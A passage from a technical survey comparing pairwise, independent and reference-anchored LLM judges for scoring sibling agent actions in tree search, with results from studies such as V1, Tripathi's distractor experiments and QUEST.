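| Prompt tokens per Game of 24 | 12,205 | 40,825 | 11,963 |
| Prompt tokens per Sudoku | 23,933 | 70,129 | 13,164 |

Comparison beat a single score in all three tasks by 2 to 6 points, which is a small difference given that the success rate with single scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points between runs. Repeated scoring did better than comparison in two of the tasks but needed two to five times as many prompt tokens. This is roughly what the error model predicts, since repeated independent scores can also reach the accuracy of a comparison but use more tokens.

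The complete method did even better, with up to 63% on AQuA and 75% on Sudoku, but it also put discarded partial solutions back into later rounds. On Sudoku, reusing discarded solutions with ordinary scores raised the success rate from 60% to 72%, more than comparison alone did. As with Agent Alpha, Zhang and colleagues had no record of which partial solutions were actually better, so they could only see whether the final answers improved.

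They decided against showing the model every partial solution at once, because prompt length was limited and models tended to overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Both problems matter less when the model scores only a few siblings together, particularly with current models.

### V1 and its tournament

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, March 2026) compares the two formats in a better-controlled way than Agent Alpha's ablation, where the two judges may have had quite different prompts. A model wrote 16 solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and then judged them itself to pick one. Hidden tests or known answers showed whether the pick was correct. In the independent format, the model rated one solution per call for correctness, from 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, it rated two solutions per call on the same scale, with nearly the same instructions, and the solution with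 the higher rating won.

V1 turns the ratings into a weighted win rate. For solution $i$ with opponents $j$ and ratings $r$, it is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

The result $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6 has weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its win rate is 0.86 rather than the unweighted average of 0.5. The minimum weight of 0.1 applies only to ties, because a one-point difference gives 0.11. Only score differences within a call count, so an offset shared by all the scores in a call cancels, and a pair rated 9 and 8 has the same effect as a pair rated 3 and 2.

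Judging all 120 pairs of 16 solutions would take many calls, so V1 chooses pairs as a Swiss chess tournament does. It starts with random pairs and compares every solution with at least two others. Then it sorts the solutions by win rate and repeatedly pairs those with similar records until it uses up its budget of 16, 32 or 48 calls. Most of the effort therefore goes to close comparisons, where another verdict is most likely to change the order.

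| Benchmark | Model | Gain over independent scoring, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 |
| HMMT | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 |
| AIME (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10.0 |
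| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 |

Some of these gains rest on very few problems. The two mathematics contests have 30 problems each, so 10 points is three problems. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real bugs, 5 points is 15 bugs. The results are still persuasive because every difference goes the same way, across three models and six benchmarks. Singh and colleagues also report a gain of 23.7 points on hard programming problems, but that is over a single attempt with no selection, so it doesn't measure how much better comparing is than scoring.

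### Whether the budgets were matched

The gains in the table are for a fixed number of solutions, but not a fixed number of judging calls. Independent scoring used 16 calls, one per solution, while V1 could use up to 48. Each V1 call produces two ratings, so with 48 calls V1 had an average of six ratings per solution. Under the error model, extra ratings would have helped the independent judge too.

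Singh and colleagues compared V1 with independent scoring at 64 calls each. V1 used 16 calls to produce solutions and 48 to judge them, while independent scoring used 32 for each. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks and independent scoring about 33%. But the extra calls for independent scoring went mostly into producing more solutions, which helps little if the judge can't tell good ones from bad. A fairer baseline would rate the same 16 solutions three times each and average the ratings, which is how *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) sets up independent scoring.

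Some evidence also suggests that the choice of pairs matters as much as the pairwise format. On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, with GPT-OSS-20B and 48 calls, V1 solved 76.3%, compared with 72.5% when the pairs were random. If the 4.6-point gain in the table also used 48 calls, independent scoring solved about 71.7%. Comparing random pairs was then less than a point better than scoring each solution once, though it used three times as many calls. The conference slides for *V1* report a 6.1-point advantage over random pairs, which would leave random pairs slightly behind independent scoring.

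Choosing which pairs to compare saves little when there are only five sibling actions. Three calls per action would make 15 calls, already more than the ten possible pairs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a tournament that compares each candidate with a neighbour and then compares all of them with $k$ leading candidates. This takes $N + k(N-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ candidates. With two leaders, the tournament needs 45 comparisons for 16 candidates, while comparing every pair needs 120. For five candidates, it needs 12 comparisons, two more than comparing every pair.

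### Where the gains come from

Much of V1's advantage seems to come from score compression in the independent ratings, which the error model leaves out. In one LiveCodeBench problem, 15 of the 16 solutions got 10 out of 10, including one that checked the wrong character of a string. The tie-breaking rule chose that solution because it was first on the list, while the pairwise judge ranked both of the problem's incorrect solutions last. In another problem, 12 solutions got full marks, but nine of them were incorrect.

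With so many ties, independent scoring did only slightly better than always taking the first candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, it repaired 28.3% of the bugs, compared with 26.3% for taking the first candidate and 33.3% for pairwise judging. A second solution helps because it lets the judge see what the first one lacks. Still, V1's independent judge used only the rating it wrote down. If it had instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, it might have broken many of the ties.

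The pairwise judge also made mistakes. In one programming problem, independent scoring gave all 16 solutions 10 out of 10 and picked the first, which by luck was the only correct one. The pairwise judge ranked that solution last. Singh and colleagues suggest that when solutions look alike, direct comparison can rank them by small differences in style. For a bug in the Django web framework, the pairwise judge preferred a patch that changed two files over a short one that worked, apparently because the longer patch looked more thorough.

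All of these candidates were finished solutions, and the judge could in principle have checked each one line by line. The version of *V1* presented at ICML 2026 adds agents that work in a Linux terminal, and finds that most of the gain remains when a smaller model does the judging. But it still compares complete attempts. A judge of sibling actions has less evidence, because clicks that open the right and wrong menus may both look reasonable until several steps later.

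## The case for scoring each action alone

People who favour independent scoring argue that comparison invites mistakes such as V1's preference for the longer Django patch. A judge comparing two candidates has to base its verdict on some difference between them, and if they are about equally good on the criterion, that difference may be tone or length. A judge that sees only one candidate has little to measure it against except the criterion.

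In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) use the analogy of a job interview. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering post might pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has stronger technical skills. They accept that comparison helps when both candidates speak equally well, because it gives the interviewer more context for judging who suits the job.

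A judge that scores each action alone can also give every candidate a low score, whereas a pairwise judge may name a winner even when all the candidates are useless. Separate scores also show the size of the gap between two candidates, which a bare verdict doesn't. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that pairs good conversations with flawed ones, judges also scored each conversation separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average, while the average gap was less than one point for each of the three weakest judges.

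Sometimes there is only one candidate to judge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) is about a judge that has to assess each step separately while a system is running. Training the judge on pairs raised its macro-F1 by 2.5 points to 90.4, so comparison can help train a judge that later assesses steps one at a time.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

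The most direct evidence for independent scoring comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They define a distractor as a feature $f$ that is irrelevant to the criterion $p$. If $y$ is an answer to the prompt $x$, and $y_f$ is the same answer with the distractor added, then a judge with rating $R$ is distracted when

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad\text{although}\quad p(y) = p(y_f)$$

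They tested three distractors: an assertive tone, dense and wordy prose, and flattery. In one example, a chatbot answers a word problem by stating that 15 people got on a bus. The correct answer is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." It repeats the mistake because the model that rewrote the answers had instructions to change the tone and leave mistakes alone.

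The judges were four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For comparisons, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the probabilities of the three possible verdicts (first, second or tie). For independent scoring, each judge rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

One experiment used six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. The judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then added a distractor to the answer it had ranked lower, asked again, and counted a flip if the judge now preferred that answer.

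Another experiment held quality fixed. It used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as using bullet points or avoiding a certain word. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then made a second version by adding the distractors. The judge's only criterion was the formatting, so the two versions should have tied.

| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring |
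|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, distractors flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of score-based preferences. The three distractors had almost the same effect, and the large judges' preferences flipped no less often than the small ones'. Tripathi and colleagues don't report a control with neutrally reworded answers, so some of the flips may come from sensitivity to any rewording, which would still be a fault, but a different one from a bias toward assertive prose.

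They also checked whether a chatbot could use distractors to climb a leaderboard. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, they ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo rating, the chess system that estimates strength from wins and losses, first using comparisons and then using scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and repeated the ranking. With comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably, while the score-based ranking changed less. However, the score-based ranking was probably not more accurate, because its bottom three included GPT-4, the strongest of the six.

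The paper's case for independent scoring rests mainly on the distractors, though it also looks at circular preferences and the influence of a third option.

### What the ties mean

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never flip and would always tie. So we'd expect low flip rates and frequent ties from a fair judge, but also from one that can't tell answers apart.

A third experiment by Tripathi and colleagues helps to separate the two. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer assertive. Without the assertive tone, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B generally identified the better answer whether they compared the answers or scored them independently, especially when the worse one broke several rules. With the assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer broke one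 or two rules. The accuracy of independent scoring hardly changed.

So the independent judges did detect some differences in quality. But breaking one rule in three is a fairly large fault, and the experiment can't show whether the scores would reflect a smaller one. Even the paper's own examples of "equal" answers include a pair that differs in quality. The prompt asks about Arctic weather and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original follows this rule, but the assertive version breaks it with "this is no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH", so a judge should prefer the original to a tie. We don't know how many of the 400 prompts had answers that were unequal in this way.

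In other data, ties clearly hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer alone from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, because the judge used only about 20 different numbers, while direct comparison tied in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference ratings favoured one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. This rate was 66% when the two reference ratings were close and 94% when they were far apart.

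That is strong evidence that GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores left out. The practical benefit was less certain, because comparison did worse than independent scoring when Landesberg compared every pair among four candidates under a strict token budget.

A judge can also seem to resist distractors only because its scores are insensitive. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech, and for one of them, making a recording louder did not change the average score. In direct comparisons, the same judge preferred the louder recording 59% of the time, a bias its scores were too coarse to show.

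Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, shows the opposite risk in a test of two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, yet the judges usually picked a winner when they compared the two answers. When they repeated the same comparison, their verdict differed from their usual one 13.6% of the time.

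For sibling actions, the right answer may be a tie or a clear preference. A click on a menu and a keyboard shortcut that opens the same menu deserve equal scores, and Tripathi's results suggest that an independent judge is more likely to give them. The settings address and Bing's home page deserve different scores, so an independent judge that ties them is wrong. The choice between scoring actions alone and comparing them depends on how often each situation comes up in a real search, which none of these experiments measured.

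### Whether stronger judges are still distracted

Tripathi and colleagues used judges that are now old, and none was a leading model even in 2025. They excluded GPT models because those models had written or edited the answers, and because the researchers couldn't get the probabilities needed to correct for position bias.

Jeong and colleagues tested GPT models on two kinds of answer pairs. In the 319 adversarial pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The 1,131 ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

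| Judge | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring does better than comparison on the adversarial pairs, but its lead falls from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, and it may be smaller still with current models. Comparison does better on the ordinary pairs by 5 to 17 points, but this overstates its advantage. For those pairs, Jeong and colleagues used the single score the judge wrote, which produces more ties than averaging over the judge's possible scores, as they did for the adversarial pairs.

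They also read 100 explanations that pairwise judges gave for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. Their remedy, PrePair, has the model analyse each answer in a separate call and gives both analyses to the pairwise judge. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 54%. Asking for both analyses in one prompt raised it only to 38%, so separating them seems to matter. GPT-4o barely improved. Agent Alpha also produces each caption in a separate call, as PrePair does with its analyses, but the captions describe what an action changed without assessing it.

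No 2026 study seems to have repeated Tripathi's full experiment with frontier models, though a few cover parts of it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In pairwise comparisons, the correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning was below 0.011 for every judge, but these were ordinary answers, not ones padded to mislead the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did use padded answers. Three of its five judges favoured them, while Claude preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Wordiness therefore seems to mislead only some judges. Neither result covers assertiveness or flattery.

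Some evidence from judges that read images counts against independent scoring. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) gave vision-language models deliberately flawed material to assess, and found comparison the most reliable format and independent scoring the least reliable. On generated images, independent scoring missed more than half of the flaws in some tests. *GenArena* (2026) had a small vision-language model score edited images from 0 to 10. The better image of a pair got the higher score only 58% of the time, and the two images tied another 24% of the time.

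### What could distract a judge of screenshots

Tripathi's three distractors are all features of text, and a judge of sibling actions also reads some text. An agent might describe one action as "Click the menu icon" and another as "Open exactly the settings page that the task requires". The second description sounds more certain, which could sway the judge, but it isn't evidence of a better result. A long rationale could also sway the judge. Flattery seems less likely, although an action description that repeats the user's wording might appeal to a judge for a similar reason.

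Screenshots can also distract a judge. Suppose the user wants Bing as their search engine, and one action opens Bing's home page while another opens the browser menu. Side by side, the home page may look like more progress because it shows Bing's name across the screen, while the menu covers only one corner and doesn't mention Bing. A large visual change can also distract the judge when the action that matters only ticks a small box, as can a cheerful but irrelevant message such as "You're all set!"

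Agent Alpha's prompt guards against some of this by giving visible proof more weight than the agent's claims. But the Bing logo is visible too, and the judge still has to work out that it's irrelevant. Requiring the judge to find differences between similar siblings could make this worse, because the only difference may be an irrelevant one.

Researchers could easily run an experiment like Tripathi's here. They could take two actions that lead to the same screen, describe one more confidently, and check whether a joint judge scores it higher. An independent judge should give both actions the same score regardless of how they are described.

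### When the scale changes the score

The main objection to independent scores is that the numbers have no fixed meaning. One sign of this is score-range bias, in which the quality of a judge's scores depends on which numbers the scale uses. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on scales of 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Since all four scales have five steps, a judge should agree with human raters equally well on each.

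On the scale from 2 to 6, two Llama judges gave most summaries a 4, and two Qwen judges leaned towards 2. This compresses the range of scores.

Fujinuma corrects the bias with contrastive decoding, which uses a small model from the same family as the judge. For each possible score $k$, the method computes

$$\log p_{\text{judge}}(k) - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}(k)$$

and picks the score with the highest result. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the small model counts. Suppose the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.50 and a 5 a probability of 0.40, while the small model gives them 0.60 and 0.15. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the result is −0.44 for the 4 and 0.03 for the 5, so the corrected score is 5. The idea is that the small model favours 4 mostly out of habit, so subtracting its preference leaves more of what the judge found in this particular summary.

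The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The small models were Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Scale | Qwen2.5 14B | Corrected | Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The correction helps most on the scales where the judge did badly and makes little difference elsewhere. It can make the scores worse if the second model is too good, because it then subtracts sound judgment along with the bias. With Qwen2.5 7B as the second model, the 14B judge's correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell to 0.28.

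Fujinuma tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and only on summaries, so we don't know how large the bias is in a frontier model that scores screenshots. A joint judge that writes numbers could have it too, and only a judge that gives verdicts without numbers avoids it entirely. Agent Alpha's scale from −1 to 1 is unusual, and Tang and colleagues don't report trying any other.

### Averaging over the possible scores

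Ties are the other half of the objection, and averaging over the judge's possible scores can break most of them. If the judge gives score $k$ the probability $P(k)$, the mean is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,P(k)$$

Suppose an independent judge rates two of the Bing actions from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Action | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Score written | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |
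| Type the settings address | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |

The written scores tie. The means put the settings address ahead by 0.45, although neither call contained any information about the other action.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 answer pairs. The last column shows the most accurate pairwise method they tried with each judge.

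| Judge | Written score | Mean score | Best pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 71.0% |

With the three small judges, mean scores were more accurate than any form of comparison. With GPT-4o, they closed more than half of the gap between scoring and comparison. Much of the apparent advantage of comparison therefore comes from reading the scores badly.

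Taking the mean helps only when the judge spreads its probability over several scores. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain itself before scoring, the standard deviation of its score distribution shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the explanation had already committed it to a number. The mean then adds little. This could be a problem with current models, which often reason at length before they answer. Some developers also don't give users access to the probabilities. In both cases, averaging the written scores from several calls is a substitute.

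A method that breaks ties can still break them wrongly. In a test from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same two attempts at a database task 100 times, with both attempts in the prompt. Its written scores from 1 to 5 favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The means broke every tie, but favoured the correct attempt only 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. Tossing a coin for each tie would have got about 56 right, so the means added information, but only enough for about 13 more correct choices.

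This remedy also conflicts somewhat with the case for ties. Tripathi and colleagues say they computed a weighted average too, but two different texts would almost never get exactly the same average, so they presumably rounded it before counting ties. Without rounding, a judge's slight bias toward assertive prose might decide many of those pairs. Jeong and colleagues' adversarial results suggest that this wouldn't cancel the benefit of scoring alone, since they used averages in those tests and scoring still beat comparison with every GPT judge in the table.

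Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, apply the same idea to agents that use websites. They trained a judge that first turns the user's instruction into a checklist and then assesses one action at a time against it. For a checklist of $L$ items, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\right)$$

In the Bing task, the checklist might be "open the search engine settings" and "select Bing". If the settings address gets 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "in progress" on the first item, and 0 for "yes" and 0.2 for "in progress" on the second, its score is 0.5. Bing's home page would score close to zero on both items if the judge sticks to the checklist, however prominent the logo is.

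Each step of the test has one good action and four rejected ones, so it resembles a choice between siblings. On tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the good action first at every step in 85% of tasks. GPT-4o did so in 15%, with the same kind of checklist and text input. Training explains much of that difference, but the checklist also helped models without special training. It raised GPT-4o's average reciprocal rank from 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means the good action always comes first and 0.5 is the score if it always comes second. Kim and colleagues didn't test a judge that sees all five actions together, so we can't tell whether one with the same checklist would have done better.

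## The case for tying comparisons to a common scale

A ranking isn't always enough, even if a judge ranks candidates better side by side. A tree search also has to choose between actions in different branches, which the judge never saw together, and a training run has to reward attempts at different tasks. Both need scores that are comparable across groups of candidates. Several research teams therefore keep the comparison but tie it to something outside the group, such as the value of the parent state or a reference answer.

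### A weak branch with a high score

The numbers in this example are invented. In the Bing task, the search has visited both the settings address and Bing's home page, and a joint judge has scored three further actions from each, using one call for each group of three.

| Branch | Next action | Score it deserves | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's home page | Open the page's own menu | 0.1 | 0.8 |
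| Bing's home page | Scroll down | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bing's home page | Click the microphone icon | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Settings address | Open the list of search engines | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Settings address | Search the settings for "Bing" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Settings address | Scroll down | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The judge ranks the actions correctly within both groups. But comparing them for differences led it to spread three nearly useless actions over most of the scale, so the best of them scores higher than the best action in the settings.

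Under a max backup, the home page branch is worth 0.8 and the settings branch 0.6. Ignoring the menu, Alpha-UCT with $c$ at 0.5 gives them sums of 1.30 and 1.10 after one visit each. The search then visits the home page two more times before the settings branch leads, 1.31 to 1.30. If no later score changed the two values, the home page would get about 63% of all visits in the long run.

Averaging would have avoided the mistake here, since the two groups average 0.20 and 0.43. It wouldn't help if the judge gave every group the same average, because all branches would then look equally good.

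*TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-search library in which one evaluator runs a knockout tournament among the candidate next steps. It scores each step by the round it reached, scaled so that the winner gets 1. The best of three hopeless steps therefore gets the same score as the best of three strong ones, and a search that always expands the highest-valued node has no basis for preferring the strong one. Another of the library's evaluators scores each step on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 20, which at least allows a whole group to score badly.

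Independent scores nominally share one scale, but a max backup still passes the largest overestimate up the tree. In the earlier error model, the call offset has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the item error has one of 0.2. If a tree contains 100 actions that all deserve 0, the highest independent score under this model will be about 0.9 on average. Scoring the actions in 20 joint calls of five lowers that only to about 0.85, because one call with a large positive offset is enough to produce a high score.

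### What verbal bands can prevent

Agent Alpha's verbal bands should rule out the example above. They assign scores between −0.5 and 0 to actions that make little or no progress, so a judge that followed them couldn't give any of the home page actions 0.8.

The bands help less when both groups fall into the same band. "Significant progress" covers 0.5 to 0.9, and in the example a gap of 0.2 was enough to misdirect the search.

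The score bands also don't specify the point from which progress is measured. Suppose the agent is on Bing's home page and opens the browser's menu. This is significant progress from the previous screen, because the agent is back on track, but it is only a first step from the start of the task, and the agent could have taken it without visiting the home page. A judge that scores the change from the previous screen will reward the agent for undoing its mistake. The top band describes a nearly complete task and the middle bands describe progress, so the prompt seems to mix the two scales.

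Tang and colleagues could test whether the bands keep scores comparable across sibling groups by placing the same screen in several groups and checking whether its score stays the same. The max backup did far better than averaging in their ablation, so the bands may work well enough in practice, but that result doesn't measure comparability directly.

### Scoring the change from the parent

One remedy is to ask the judge explicitly for the change from the parent's value, then add that change to the parent's value. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this in Budget-Aware Value Tree, a search method for answering questions that require several web searches, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person's birthplace.

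The value of a state runs from 1, where a correct answer is impossible on current information, to 10, where it is certain. The original question starts at 1. After each step, the judge receives the history so far and the previous value, and returns a whole number from −4 to +4. The search adds this number to the previous value and limits the result to between 1 and 10. The prompt tells the judge to give −1 or less to a step that adds nothing useful.

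In the Bing example, suppose the settings address gets +4 and Bing's home page gets −1. Their values are then 5 and 1, the minimum. If the best next action in each group gets +2, those actions have values of 7 and 3. Even if the judge is much too generous and gives the action after the home page +4, that action only reaches 5, because its score is added to its parent's low value.

Li and colleagues had a different reason for scoring changes. They wanted to counter the overconfidence of judges that score absolute quality.

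The weakness is that errors can add up. If every change has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the value after nine steps has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A judge that scored every change half a point too high would overstate the value by 4.5 points after nine steps, so long branches would look better just because they are long. An error early in a branch also affects every value below it.

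This problem may be smaller than it sounds, because the prompt also describes five levels of absolute value. At a value of 5 or 6, for example, the judge should have several key facts but still lack at least one important one. A judge could decide which level the new state has reached and subtract the previous value. Its errors would then not accumulate, but it would be scoring absolute quality in a different format.

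The scale matters a great deal to this search because of how it picks the next node. If $V$ is a node's value divided by 10 and $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains, the chance of choosing the node is proportional to

$$V^{1/r}$$

With the full budget left, a node worth 0.6 is twice as likely to be chosen as one worth 0.3. With a quarter left, it is 16 times as likely. Scale errors grow in the same way. A branch rated 0.6 that should be rated 0.5 gets 1.2 times its proper weight with the full budget and about twice its proper weight with a quarter left.

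The method did well on four sets of questions. With GPT-OSS-20B and at most five searches per question, it gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time. A majority vote over separate attempts was exactly right 19.4% of the time with five searches and 33.4% with 20. The ablation used the same model and ten searches.

| Version | Exactly right, average |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over separate attempts | 26.8% |
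| Tree, next node chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the judge's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Using the judge's values raised the tree search's score by 9.4 points. But no version used a judge that scored absolute quality, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from scoring changes rather than absolute quality. The one-time planning step and the instructions to search wider or deeper may also have contributed to the lead over majority voting.

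After the first answer appears, the search sets each node's value to the average of its own score and its children's values. Averaging makes a single overrated child less harmful than it is under Agent Alpha's max backup. Li and colleagues name computer-control benchmarks such as OSWorld as future work, and warn that actions there may be irreversible and rewards may come much later.

### A scored example in the prompt

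A simpler method is to show the judge an example with its score. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. It passed a question only if the correct answer scored higher than each of the other three.

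For each question, the researchers picked another question at random from the same category, such as mathematics or safety, and had the judge score an answer to it once. They then included that question, answer and score in the prompt for all four answers to be judged.

| Prompt | One call per answer | Eight calls, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Correct answer as example | 72.4% | – |
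| Wrong answer as example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | – |
| No example, one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The example added one or two points when the judge was called once and almost nothing when it was called eight times. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as a correct answer from the same category, which suggests that the example made the judge use the scale more consistently without giving it information about the category. These gains are about as large as the margin of error. Adding a sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, helped more.

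But the test gives little evidence about whether scores are comparable between groups. All four answers to a question shared the same example, and the judge only had to rank those four. Each question had a different example, scored by a single noisy call. If an example's score was two points too high, it could have shifted all four answers' scores without changing their order.

For a tree search, it would make more sense to use the same example in every call and to check its score carefully. The prompt might show a half-finished task with a score of 0.5. A proper test would measure whether the same screen gets the same score in different sibling groups, which Lail and Markham had no reason to do.

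### Comparing with a fixed reference answer

A judge can also compare every candidate with the same reference answer. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) adopted this method in *QUEST* after two others failed. They were training agents that search the web and write reports, and needed a score for each report to use as a reward.

They first scored each report alone. The judge rated every criterion "not satisfied" (0), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "satisfied" (1). The total was close to 1 in about half of cases, so it barely separated good reports from poor ones. They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger teacher model, and recorded a win, tie or loss. Early in training the agent lost nearly every time, and the scores fell towards zero.

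Both failures matter because of how the training method works. It computes the advantage of attempt $i$ over other attempts at the same task as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt gets 1, or every attempt gets 0, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

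In the final design, the judge reads the candidate and a reference report together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average turns these into totals between 0 and 1, $J_c$ for the candidate and $J_r$ for the reference. The candidate's score is

$$\frac{J_c}{J_c + J_r}$$

If the candidate gets 0.72 and the reference 0.80, the score is 0.474. A report can now lose every comparison and still earn more than one that loses by a wider margin. The training run converts the scores into five levels of reward:

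| Score | Candidate's total, relative to the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | At least 100% | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The ratio removes leniency that multiplies both totals by the same factor, but not leniency that adds the same amount to both. If the judge raises both totals by 10%, the score stays at 0.474. If it adds 0.1 to both, the score rises to 0.477 and the reward goes from 0.5 to 0.75. Subtracting the reference's total from the candidate's would remove the effect of the added 0.1 but not of the 10% increase.

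A reference also makes scores comparable between calls, but only to the extent that the references are equally good. A score of 0.5 means that the report is as good as its reference. If the reference is excellent on one task and mediocre on another, the same score represents different quality. This is a problem for the filter for training examples, which applies the same threshold of 0.475 to every task of this kind. It is less of a problem for the advantage formula, which compares only attempts at the same task.

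Xie, Lin and colleagues describe the first two methods as unsuccessful and don't compare agents trained with all three. Their account is good evidence that the first two scores failed to discriminate in this project. It doesn't show that the judge's new scores are more accurate.

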